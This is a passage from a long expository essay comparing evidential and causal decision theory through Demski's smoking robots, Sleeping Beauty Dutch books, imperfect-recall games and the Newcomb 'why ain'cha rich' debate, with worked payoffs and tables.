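At 95%, they smoke just over half the time. The commenter checked both formulas with a short simulation. EDT smoke-lovers do worse than CDT smoke-lovers across the whole range, though the gap closes as n approaches 1 and the robots become sure of their type.

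### Would an early choice of policy help?

Demski thought that choosing a policy in advance would not help the EDT robots, because they never learn their type and so cannot go back to a position where they knew less.

Another commenter argued that this depends on what a policy may contain. If a robot can choose a program that consults its true utility function, there might be an equilibrium in which every robot turns itself into a CDT agent. Someone pointed out in reply that the robots that don't love smoking would refuse. Such a robot doesn't know its type, so it thinks the program might discover a love of smoking and smoke, which would waste money by its present utility function. It would prefer to write its own dislike of smoking into the program, but doing so would itself be evidence about its type, which would probably cancel the benefit of switching. The commenter accepted this. So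 in the set-up as Demski described it, CDT has a real advantage of about 10 for every smoke-lover.

### Reversing the payoffs

The same discussion contains a reversed version of the problem. The robots and the hunter are the same, except that the robots no longer care whether they live or die. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking but then becomes terribly ill and loses 100, unless the hunter kills it first. The other robots hate smoking.

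| | Smokes, dies | Smokes, survives | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover's utility | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Other robot's utility | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so every smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, abstains, and gets 0.

An EDT smoke-lover can infer that a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover, because the other robots never have a reason to smoke, whatever they believe. If it smokes, it can therefore expect to die before it falls ill. It values smoking at about +10, so it smokes and gets +10. With ε at 0.01, the exact expected value is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, still well above 0.

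This looks like the "analogous setup" that someone in the same discussion claimed nobody could find. It has no predictor. The utility function causes both the act and the robot's place on the hunter's list, and the commenter who proposed the setup saw no mistake in this causal structure that could explain why CDT fails. A CDT smoke-lover also can't complain that the EDT smoke-lovers had better luck, as two-boxers complain about one-boxers who found a full box, because the hunter destroys all smoke-lovers alike and each of them could have had the 10.

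CDT would get this case right if smoke-lovers made up more than 90% of the robots, because smoking is worth 100n − 90, where n is the proportion of smoke-lovers. But the commenter noted that other payoffs will bring the problem back as long as the robot isn't certain of its type. For instance, if 95% of the robots are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth +5, but it would be worth −40 again if the penalty for illness were 1,000 instead of 100.

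Choosing a policy early doesn't help a CDT robot that can choose only between smoking and abstaining, since it still values a policy of smoking at −40. A policy of smoking only if the robot turns out to be a smoke-lover would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. CDT smoke-lovers would adopt that policy and get the 10, but carrying it out would require a program that reads their utility function. The example therefore meets the conditions for a clean counterexample only if the robots' programs can't read their utility functions.

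### The second equilibrium

EDT's success in the reversed case also depends on what the other EDT robots do. The argument that only a smoke-lover would smoke holds only if smoke-lovers smoke on purpose. If robots smoke only when exploring, both types smoke at the rate ε, and a robot that smokes is equally likely to be either type. The EDT smoke-lover then computes −40, as the CDT robot does, and abstains. This is also an equilibrium, since no robot has a reason to change.

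At the tipping point, smoking is worth nothing to a smoke-lover. This happens when nine in ten of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. If there are equal numbers of each type, the smoke-lovers must then smoke nine times as often as the others. If ε is 0.01 and the robots learn from past behaviour, smoke-lovers who have smoked more than 9% of the time will move towards all smoking, and those who have smoked less will move towards abstaining. EDT alone doesn't determine where the population starts.

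So EDT robots earn 10 more per smoke-lover than CDT robots in one equilibrium and the same in the other. Demski's original problem has only one equilibrium, in which the EDT smoke-lovers lose. The reversed case shows that EDT can outperform CDT among agents who don't know their preferences, but its advantage is less secure than CDT's in the original.

CDT can also reach the better result if the robot can learn from its own intentions. In a population where the smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't, a CDT robot that discovers it is about to smoke updates its probability of being a smoke-lover to 0.99. When it then compares the acts causally, smoking is worth 9 and abstaining 0, so it smokes. Smoking is therefore ratifiable. Abstaining is ratifiable too, because a robot that discovers it is about to abstain concludes that it probably isn't a smoke-lover, and that smoking would make it ill.

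This shows that the CDT robot's loss comes from ignoring what its choice reveals. But it doesn't explain how a CDT robot that initially values smoking at −40 would come to intend to smoke. A world-model that has access to the robot's intentions also already contains some of the self-knowledge that Demski removed. With that knowledge, an EDT robot would behave the same way, since its intention would screen off the act from its type.

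### The magic sword

One participant denied that CDT makes any mistake in the reversed case, and retold the story to show why. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds and afflicts an evil person with extreme itchiness for life. A good person values taking the sword at +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil. An evil person values taking it at 0 if she is good and −100 if she is evil. Leaving the sword is worth 0 to everyone.

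The good people correspond to the smoke-lovers, with one number changed. An evil person who imagines being good now expects 0 from the sword, whereas the other robots expected −100. The participant thought the original should also have used 0. The change doesn't affect the result. If good people nearly always take the sword and evil people take it only when exploring, 1% of the time, an evil EDT agent values taking it at about −1 and still leaves it.

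Suppose a good person believes that most people are evil and knows nothing that sets her apart from them. She should leave the sword alone. Reaching for it might be a sign that she is good, but that should not reassure her much. A real person might notice a warm feeling when she imagines wielding the sword and conclude that she is good, but the participant regarded this as "side-channel information" that the problem doesn't include. Someone without this information, who could learn about her decision procedure only by seeing what she decided, should follow CDT.

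The reply is strong, but it assumes that good and evil people have never made different choices that would reveal which they were. If no one in the kingdom has yet taken the sword on purpose, taking it is not evidence of goodness. This is the second equilibrium, in which an EDT agent also leaves the sword.

EDT and CDT disagree only where good people do take the sword and evil people don't. Suppose that 99% of those who have taken it were good and flourished. A good CDT agent may know this, but she gives it no weight, because intervening on her act removes the link between the act and her character. She is right that taking the sword won't make her good. The EDT agent needs only the information that people who reason as she does and end up taking the sword are good. One can reasonably question whether it is rational to use that information before acting, but the good EDT agents in this kingdom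 average about 10 and the good CDT agents about 0.

### Two utility functions, one calculation

The commenter who reversed the payoffs doubted that either example says much about EDT or CDT, and traced both to an inconsistency in how the robots calculate. Write S₁ for being a smoke-lover and S₂ for being the other type, and U₁ and U₂ for the two utility functions. An EDT smoke-lover values an act at

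P(S₁ | a) · U₁(S₁, a) + P(S₂ | a) · U₁(S₂, a).

The probabilities allow for the possibility that the robot isn't a smoke-lover, but the utilities are a smoke-lover's throughout. The robot therefore uses its actual preferences to calculate how much it would enjoy smoking if it were the type that doesn't enjoy smoking. In the commenter's words, the agents "fail to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge". An agent that was consistently ignorant of its preferences would use U₂ in the second term.

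With that change, both types do the same calculation, so a robot can't learn its type from its act, and EDT and CDT agree. In the hunter's original problem, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot smokes. In the reversed problem, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot abstains. Leaving exploration aside, the robots earn the following.

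| | Original: smoke-lover | Original: other | Reversed: smoke-lover | Reversed: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −100 | 0 | +10 or 0 | 0 |
| CDT | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either theory, consistently ignorant | −90 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagnosis explains why the robots are odd test subjects, but making them consistent can lower their payoffs. The consistent robots do slightly worse than the CDT robots in the original problem, because those that don't love smoking now pay for cigarettes. In the reversed problem, they miss out on the 10 that EDT smoke-lovers can earn. A utility function that affects a robot's action but isn't reflected in its beliefs still carries information about the robot's type, and that information helps each theory's robots in one of the two problems.

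Sjölander proves that CDT earns at least as much as EDT if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their earnings only through their acts. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of win for EDT, because it doesn't cover Demski's robots, whose acts vary with their utility functions. In Sjölander's definitions, both theories maximise an average over the population, in which each agent's outcome counts by that agent's own utility, so all followers of a theory choose the same act, as the consistent robots do. Sjölander also defines a "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises its own utility under an intervention, given everything that makes it the agent it is. A follower of this theory with correct beliefs would smoke in both problems if it was a smoke-lover and abstain if it wasn't, but it would have to know its type to hold those beliefs.

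### The "gain" rule

Demski called the reversed case an excellent example and looked for a rule that would handle both problems. It should use what an act reveals about the agent's type, as EDT does, without treating the act as a way of changing that type. Demski's proposal, for choices between two acts a and b, was to pick the act with the larger gain:

Gain(a) = E[U | a] − E[U | a, do(b)].

The agent first updates its beliefs on doing a, then holds them fixed and calculates how much better a is than switching to b. This works in the original problem. Whatever a smoke-lover believes about its type, its gain is 10 from smoking and −10 from abstaining, so it smokes.

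For the reversed problem, Demski calculated a gain of +10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, which would again have given the right answer. The commenter found a mistake in the second figure. A smoke-lover that updates on abstaining has to compare its 0 with what smoking would bring it under the same beliefs, and those beliefs make smoking look terrible. Its gain from abstaining is

90 − 100 · P(smoke-lover | abstains).

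The gain from smoking is at most 10, so abstaining has the larger gain whenever this probability is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, the probability is at most 0.5, because smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others. Even if all smoke-lovers smoke, the rule gives a gain of about 89 for abstaining and 9 for smoking, so a smoke-lover that followed the rule would stop smoking.

The rule fails because it compares two gains that the agent calculates under different beliefs. When a smoke-lover abstains, the rule gives a high score for avoiding an illness that threatens only the other type of robot. The commenter compared the rule to Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory (2013) and suspected that the gain rule would also produce circular preferences, as Ahmed had shown for Wedgwood's theory in 2012. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than it had seemed to and noted that it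 resembles Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Jeffrey's test doesn't compare scores from different states of belief, but in the reversed problem it approves both smoking and abstaining, so it doesn't settle which one a smoke-lover should choose.

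## What happens when an agent has not yet calculated, or has forgotten?

The agent in the commenter's mission example doesn't know the result of a calculation because it hasn't done it yet. This is a more ordinary gap in knowledge than the one Demski's robots have.

### The mission

The agent must decide whether to attempt a mission. Not trying is worth 0, failing −1,000 and succeeding 100. Its chance of success starts at 50%. It can run a calculation, at a loss of 10, that will move this probability to 1% or 99%, and it considers the two results equally likely. If the result is 99%, an attempt is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so the agent will try. If it is 1%, an attempt is worth −989, so the agent won't.

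A CDT agent values its options as follows, and therefore calculates.

| First step | Expected utility under CDT |
|---|---|
| Calculate | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 89 − 10 = 34.5 |
| Try blind | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450 |
| Don't try | 0 |

The commenter thought that an EDT agent could not settle on always calculating. If it always calculated, it would try only when the result was 99%. Trying would then be evidence that the chance of success was 99%, so the agent would value trying blind, without calculating, at 89 and would do that instead. If it did this often, trying would become weaker evidence of a 99% chance. The commenter therefore expected the agent to mix the two, usually calculating but sometimes trying blind. The argument holds whatever the calculation costs, since even a free calculation would be worth only 44.5.

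The other participant objected that an EDT agent would also condition on not having calculated yet. Happy dogs wag their tails, but wagging a dog's tail by hand reveals nothing about its mood. Likewise, when the agent tries without having calculated, it succeeds only half the time. Trying without calculating is therefore worth −450 under EDT too, so the agent always calculates except when it is exploring.

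The commenter withdrew the example because it mixed two descriptions of the process. In the first, calculating is one of the acts, so the agent knows whether it has calculated. In the second, calculating is part of what produces the act of trying, so "try without calculating" isn't a separate option. The example took the value of 89 from the second description and the choice of whether to calculate from the first.

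### An agent with no record

Nobody in the discussion worked out how badly designed an agent would have to be for the example to hold, but the same numbers are enough to construct such an agent. Suppose the result of the calculation goes straight to the machinery that launches missions, and the part of the agent that compares acts never learns whether a calculation took place. Its log lists only each attempt and the outcome.

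An EDT agent of this kind judges trying by all its past attempts together. Let q be the share of missions on which it tries blind, and suppose it calculates on the rest. Half of its calculations lead to an attempt, so the average value of an attempt is

E[U | try] = (−450q + 89(1 − q)/2) / (q + (1 − q)/2).

When q is 0, the expression equals 89, as the commenter said. As q rises, the blind attempts lower the average until trying is worth the same as calculating. Setting the expression equal to 34.5 gives q = 27.25/511.75, or about 5.3%. About one attempt in ten is then blind, and 94% of all attempts succeed. If the agent tried blind less often than this, trying would look better than calculating in its log, and it would start trying blind more often.

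The agent's average payoff is 0.9468 × 34.5 − 0.0532 × 450, which is about 8.7. (This follows the commenter in leaving the cost of the calculation out of the value of an attempt. If the log also charged the 10 to attempts that followed a calculation, the agent would try blind 4.4% of the time and average about 13.2.)

A CDT agent with the same log knows that an intervention on trying would break the link between trying and a good result. It therefore leaves the chance of success at 50%, values trying blind at −450, and averages 34.5 per mission. CDT outperforms EDT here by about 26 per mission, but the design fault is obvious and very easy to fix. If the log had one more column recording whether the agent had calculated, the EDT agent would calculate every time.

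### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have studied a more respectable agent who can't tell what she has already done. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, she can't tell from anything in the room which day it is.

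When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

One way to test these answers is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock proposed one against halfers in 2004, in which a bookie sells Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Rachael Briggs proposed a different one in 2010. The table gives Beauty's net gain from each bet.

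| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: each awakening | +10 | −10, twice |
| Hitchcock: total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs: each awakening | −20 | +5, twice |
| Briggs: total | −5 | −5 |

Anyone would accept the Sunday bets if the bookie slightly improved the terms. Whether Beauty accepts the later bets depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs. Her choice on Monday is strong evidence about her choice on Tuesday, since she will reason from exactly the same information on both days, but it doesn't cause that choice. A CDT agent counts only the current bet, while an EDT agent who accepts a bet assumes that, if the coin landed tails, she accepts it on both days.

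A CDT halfer values Hitchcock's second bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so she accepts it if offered any small extra payment, and she loses about 5 however the coin lands. An EDT halfer values it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and refuses, as Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A CDT thirder also refuses, because the bet is worth about −3.3 to her.

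The EDT thirder loses about 5 on Briggs's bets. She values the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she accepts it if it comes with a small sweetener. The CDT thirder values it at about −3.3 and the EDT halfer at −5, so both refuse it.

Briggs also proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are immune to Dutch books, as long as Beauty has the same information at every awakening. The extra awakening after tails should count once in her calculation. A CDT thirder counts it in the probabilities, and an EDT halfer counts it in the payoffs. A CDT halfer doesn't count it at all, and an EDT thirder counts it twice, in both the probabilities and the payoffs.

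The two kinds of halfer can disagree even when the options aren't nearly tied. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* uses a bet that costs $40 and pays $100 on heads. A CDT halfer values it at 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $40 = $10, and an EDT halfer values it at 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $80 = −$10.

So these bets don't favour either theory until someone settles what Beauty should believe. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and concludes that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem. A thirder can use the same results to reject EDT.

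### Two further sets of bets

Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, tried to break this tie with a generalised version of the problem in which CDT thirders also face a sure loss. Hitchcock's bets already guarantee a loss for CDT halfers, so the two arguments together would count against CDT whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. Korzukhin attributes the thirders' loss to CDT letting the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision. For example, Beauty may be certain that she acts the same way at every awakening, but when she evaluates a bet causally, she still considers what would happen if she accepted it now and refused it on the other day.

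This doesn't contradict Briggs, whose proof covers a narrower class of problems. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) proves a related result for "additive" games, where each act contributes a fixed amount to the total regardless of what Beauty does at other awakenings, and her acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she sees. In such games, a CDT thirder always earns the highest average any policy could earn, so she can't be led into a sure loss. Korzukhin's scenario presumably lies outside this class.

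Conitzer also found bets that work against EDT whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and again forgets Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, Beauty may pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she may pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

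| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after black. Conitzer argues that both halfers and thirders should consider these three cases equally likely, so the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. A CDT agent values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An EDT agent notices that black and white play the same role, so if she accepts in the white room, she would surely accept in the black one. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, accepts, and loses 2 for certain. CDT agents take only the first bet and gain 1 on average.

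Betting in a black room loses money only when Monday was black and Tuesday grey. The EDT agent goes wrong because the white room has ruled out that case, so she counts her black-room bets only in cases where they win.

An EDT agent could avoid this by treating her choice as evidence only about awakenings at which she sees the same colour. She would then calculate −2 and refuse, as the CDT agent does. But it is hard for a follower of EDT to justify ignoring such good evidence when the two rooms differ only in paint colour, so I think the example is a real problem for EDT rather than a trick with definitions.

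### Three awakenings

The reverse case involves no coin toss, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. In Conitzer's game "Three Awakenings", Beauty wakes on three days with no memory of the other awakenings, and each time she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times.

Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her total by $100, from $200 to $300 if both are Left and from $0 to $100 if both are Right. A CDT agent therefore presses Right, and since she reasons the same way each day, she gets $100 in total. An EDT agent expects her other choices to match the one she is making, so she presses Left each day and gets $200.

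EDT wins here with no predictor and no dispute about what causes what. But forgetting isn't enough to produce this win, because the EDT agent's choice must also tell her something new about how she chooses. If she already knew her own strategy, as in Demski's theorem, and drew her act separately each day, pressing Left would be no evidence about the other days, and she could get stuck on Right as well. The CDT agent could also avoid the loss by committing on Sunday to press Left, so the game isn't the clean counterexample that the original claim requires.

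### Policies that are best in advance

Both theories are also connected more generally to the policy that Beauty would choose on Sunday. In a *memoryless environment*, an agent repeatedly makes an observation and acts on it without remembering anything earlier. Her policy gives the probability of each act after each observation. If she forms her beliefs as a thirder does, every policy that is best in advance is consistent with CDT. That is, she sees no reason to depart from such a policy now if she expects to follow it at every other moment.

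Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein already had a version of this result in the paper that introduced the absentminded driver. The driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether she has already passed one. With their payoffs, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second takes her home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her expected payoff is

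4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose she follows this policy and has arrived at an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so a thirder weights them in the ratio 1 to p. At the first exit, continuing causes a gain of 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. At the second, it causes a loss of 3. The weighted total is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so a CDT thirder is content to keep to the policy. A CDT halfer would give the first exit a probability of 2/3 rather than the thirder's 3/5, and so would prefer to continue.

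The expression 4 − 6p is also the slope of the advance payoff, 4p − 3p², and the general proof relies on this match. When an act becomes slightly more probable, the advance payoff changes by the act's causal effect at each point where the agent might take it, weighted by how often she reaches that point. A thirder assigns each point a probability proportional to that frequency. So if a CDT thirder expected to gain by changing her act, a small change of policy would have raised the advance payoff, and her policy wouldn't have been the best.

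The converse fails, because a policy can be consistent with CDT and thirding without being the best. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the policies consistent with CDT and thirding are exactly those that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, which suboptimal policies can also meet. Always pressing Right in Three Awakenings is an example. If Beauty may randomise separately each day, the best policy is to press Right with probability 0.146, which earns about $220.70 on average. A CDT agent who already followed that policy would have no reason to leave it, but one who always pressed Right would also have no reason to change, and would keep earning $100.

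A similar result holds for EDT combined with halfing. Suppose the agent treats her act as settling what she does whenever she makes the same observation, and holds fixed what she does after other observations. A halfer divides the probability of each course of events among the awakenings within it. When she adds up the value over those awakenings, the division cancels out, and she gets the payoff she would have calculated in advance. So if she is following a policy that is best in advance, she will find no better act when she wakes.

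When only one observation is possible, the EDT halfer's test is stronger than the CDT thirder's, because she compares whole policies and not just small changes. She would reject always pressing Right in favour of the $220.70 policy. When several observations are possible, she too can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best, because she adjusts her response to one observation at a time. Conitzer's coloured-rooms example shows what goes wrong if she tries to adjust several responses at once after learning which observation she has made.

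This narrower version of EDT differs from CDT only if the agent can face the same decision with the same information more than once in a single run. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that the two theories otherwise have the same equilibria. In Conitzer's experiment, Beauty never sees white twice or black twice, so the narrow EDT agent and the CDT agent both refuse the losing bet.

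The best policy can be hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that it is computationally hard even to tell whether any policy reaches a given payoff, to within a fixed margin. Policies consistent with CDT are easier to search for, and according to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), every game of this kind has at least one. This is a practical advantage for CDT, but the policy found may not be a good one.

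*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this approach to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose she gives that possibility a probability of 1/2 and cares about the real agent's money. One-boxing then has a 1/2 chance of causing the predictor to supply the million, which far outweighs the $1,000 she might give up, so a CDT agent takes one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, suitable beliefs of this kind also make the policy that is best in advance consistent with CDT in other such problems.

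Forgetting therefore gives neither theory a general advantage. CDT with thirding does as well as any policy can when payoffs add up. EDT does better when Beauty must coordinate with herself and her current choice is her only evidence about her other choices. Both advantages disappear if she can choose a policy on Sunday and keep to it. Her choice then causes everything she does later in the week, so an EDT agent and a CDT agent would choose the same policy.

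## Do the riches of one-boxers count as outperforming?

In Newcomb's problem, EDT agents earn $979,000 more on average than CDT agents. If both face the same problem, EDT outperforms CDT, and we don't need examples involving robots or sleepers who lose their memories to show that it can. Defenders of CDT accept this figure but deny that the two groups face the same problem in the sense that matters.

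### The argument from riches

One-boxers' favourite argument takes its name from a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" It has three premises.

1. People who one-box average $990,000.
2. People who two-box average $11,000.
3. The agent knows both of these facts before she chooses.

The conclusion is that it would be irrational for her to take both boxes, and that CDT is therefore mistaken, since it implies that she should. Arif Ahmed considers this a strong argument for one-boxing.

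None of the premises is about rationality, so the argument also needs a link between being rich and being rational. One candidate is that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that expected return, in this sense, is just the quantity EDT maximises, so anyone who rejects EDT will reject the link too. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

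Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a different explanation in 1978, and David Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. One-boxers are richer because nearly all of them had a million dollars in front of them. If 100 people take one box and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group, then 99 of the one-boxers had the million in front of them, compared with one of the two-boxers.

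| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty box. They do worse overall only because almost all the full boxes went to one-boxers. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. It also occurs when doctors give a good drug mainly to their sickest patients, so that patients who take it die more often than patients who don't.

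Joyce's version of the story makes the causalist reply more intuitive. On Monday, a psychologist who knows you very well offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. The structure is the same as in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to see how refusing the bill could increase your bank balance.

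### Opportunities and decisions

Wells uses a problem called Bluecomb to distinguish doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer replaces the predictor. Yesterday he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he judged that the agent had blue eyes. Two agents, Blue and Green, face the problem every month. Blue has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and nearly always leaves with $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both boxes, and nearly always leaves with $1,000. Blue becomes far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind every month, while Green could not have done better.

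If blue-eyed people tended to one-box and everyone else tended to two-box, an argument of the same form as the one above would show that one-boxing is rational in Bluecomb. Nobody accepts that conclusion, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because an agent who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice.

Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, and gives the million to people who have it. EDT's followers usually have E. On this account, they get rich because they have E, just as Blue gets rich because of blue eyes, and their wealth is no more a sign of good decisions than Blue's is.

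Wealth can still be a sign of good decisions. In another of Wells's examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Watson takes the box for free each month and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays $3,000 for it and loses $2,000 on average. Both get the check half the time, so bad luck doesn't explain Dudley's poverty.

Wells asks whether the agents chose in the same *circumstances*. A circumstance, which Lewis called a "dependency hypothesis", is a complete account of whether and how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her act. Newcomb's problem has two relevant circumstances, a full box and an empty one, and one-boxers face the full box far more often than two-boxers do.

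By this standard, the reversed version of Demski's robot problem is better evidence for EDT than Newcomb's problem is, because all the smoke-lovers in it have the same opportunities.

The three awakenings are harder to classify. At each awakening, the EDT agent chooses between $200 and $300, while the CDT agent chooses between nothing and $100. A defender of CDT could say that the CDT agent had worse opportunities every time, but would have to admit that the agent created those opportunities herself.

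### What the agent can foresee

Ahmed grants that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. But Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed finds this "beside the point". Ahmed cares about the return that the agent can foresee from the evidence she has when she chooses. She doesn't know whether the opaque box is full, but she knows that nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million and that nearly everyone who takes both doesn't.

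The appeal to foreseeable returns is a good answer to Bluecomb. A blue-eyed agent who knows her eye colour can foresee that the million is probably there and that taking both boxes will add $1,000 to it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has E. If she learned whether she had it, and E was the only link between her choice and the prediction, an EDT agent would take both boxes too. So Bluecomb shows that average wealth alone proves nothing about rationality, but it doesn't refute an argument from foreseeable returns.

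The argument from riches also counts against EDT, most clearly when both boxes are transparent. The predictor again puts in the million only if he expects the agent to take one box. EDT and CDT both tell her to take both boxes, since she can see what they contain, so their followers nearly always find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. People who would take one box whatever they saw nearly always find the million, and they could ask EDT's followers, as well as CDT's, why they aren't rich.

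Ahmed replies that someone looking at an empty box can't foresee getting a million from it. Schwarz objects that "foreseeable" now means the expected payoff at the time of choice, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. EDT is the view that agents should maximise this expected payoff, so the argument "has EDT as a premise".

Without this restriction, the argument would also support false conclusions. Schwarz points out that everyone who flies first class is rich and most people in economy are poorer, but buying a first-class ticket doesn't make people rich. There are also bets on which followers of CDT consistently earn more than followers of EDT.

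Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses but must pay a fee not to look. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 before the fee if she doesn't, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. A CDT agent looks, takes both boxes and averages $101,000, so the EDT agent is still richer on average if the fee is below $799,000.

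The person who ends up richest on average looks inside the opaque box for free and then takes only that box, even when she sees that it is empty. She averages $900,000, but one time in ten she knowingly leaves with nothing. If EDT's supporters use their followers' average wealth as an argument against CDT here, they must also admire her.

### Can both sides agree on what counts as the same choice?

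These comparisons clearly need some restriction. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for their theory.

The answer depends on which comparisons are acceptable. Ahmed compares people who had the same information when they chose, and one-boxers then do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz compares people who faced the same relevant circumstances outside their control, including the contents of the box, and two-boxers then do better. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. Its supporters compare people across a whole type of situation, so they count a person who sees a full transparent box and one who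 sees an empty box as facing the same problem. People who always take one box then do best.

Ahmed says nobody can justify comparing only people with the same box contents without assuming what is in dispute. Schwarz agrees, and says the same of Ahmed's comparison and the one FDT's supporters prefer.

Both sides might accept that two groups had the same opportunities if they differed only in what they chose and in whatever their choices made a difference to. But applying this condition requires first deciding between the causal and the evidential view of making a difference. On the causal view, the comparison is unfair because the one-boxers' choices didn't cause what was in the box, while on the evidential view it is fair because their choices were evidence of what was in it.

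Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to avoid this stalemate in 2016 with a problem in which a perfect predictor fills three crates and the agent may choose one. Crate B pays more than A if he predicted A, and the same otherwise, so a CDT agent rules out A. She then knows he didn't predict A. Crate C pays more than B if he predicted B, and the same if he predicted C, so she rules out B as well and chooses C. The predictor foresaw this and left all three crates empty, whereas people who choose A get $1,000,000.

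In Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can say that two-boxers do better than one-boxers when the contents of the box are held fixed. Hare and Hedden argue that she can't say this about the crates, since with three empty crates all choices pay the same. But she doesn't need to, because someone facing three empty crates lost nothing by choosing C. Wells likewise holds that his criticism of the usual argument applies to Hare and Hedden's.

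### Fair problems

*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a different test. A problem is "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. A mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT is unfair to everyone else. So is a predictor who rewards people for following "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first alphabetically.

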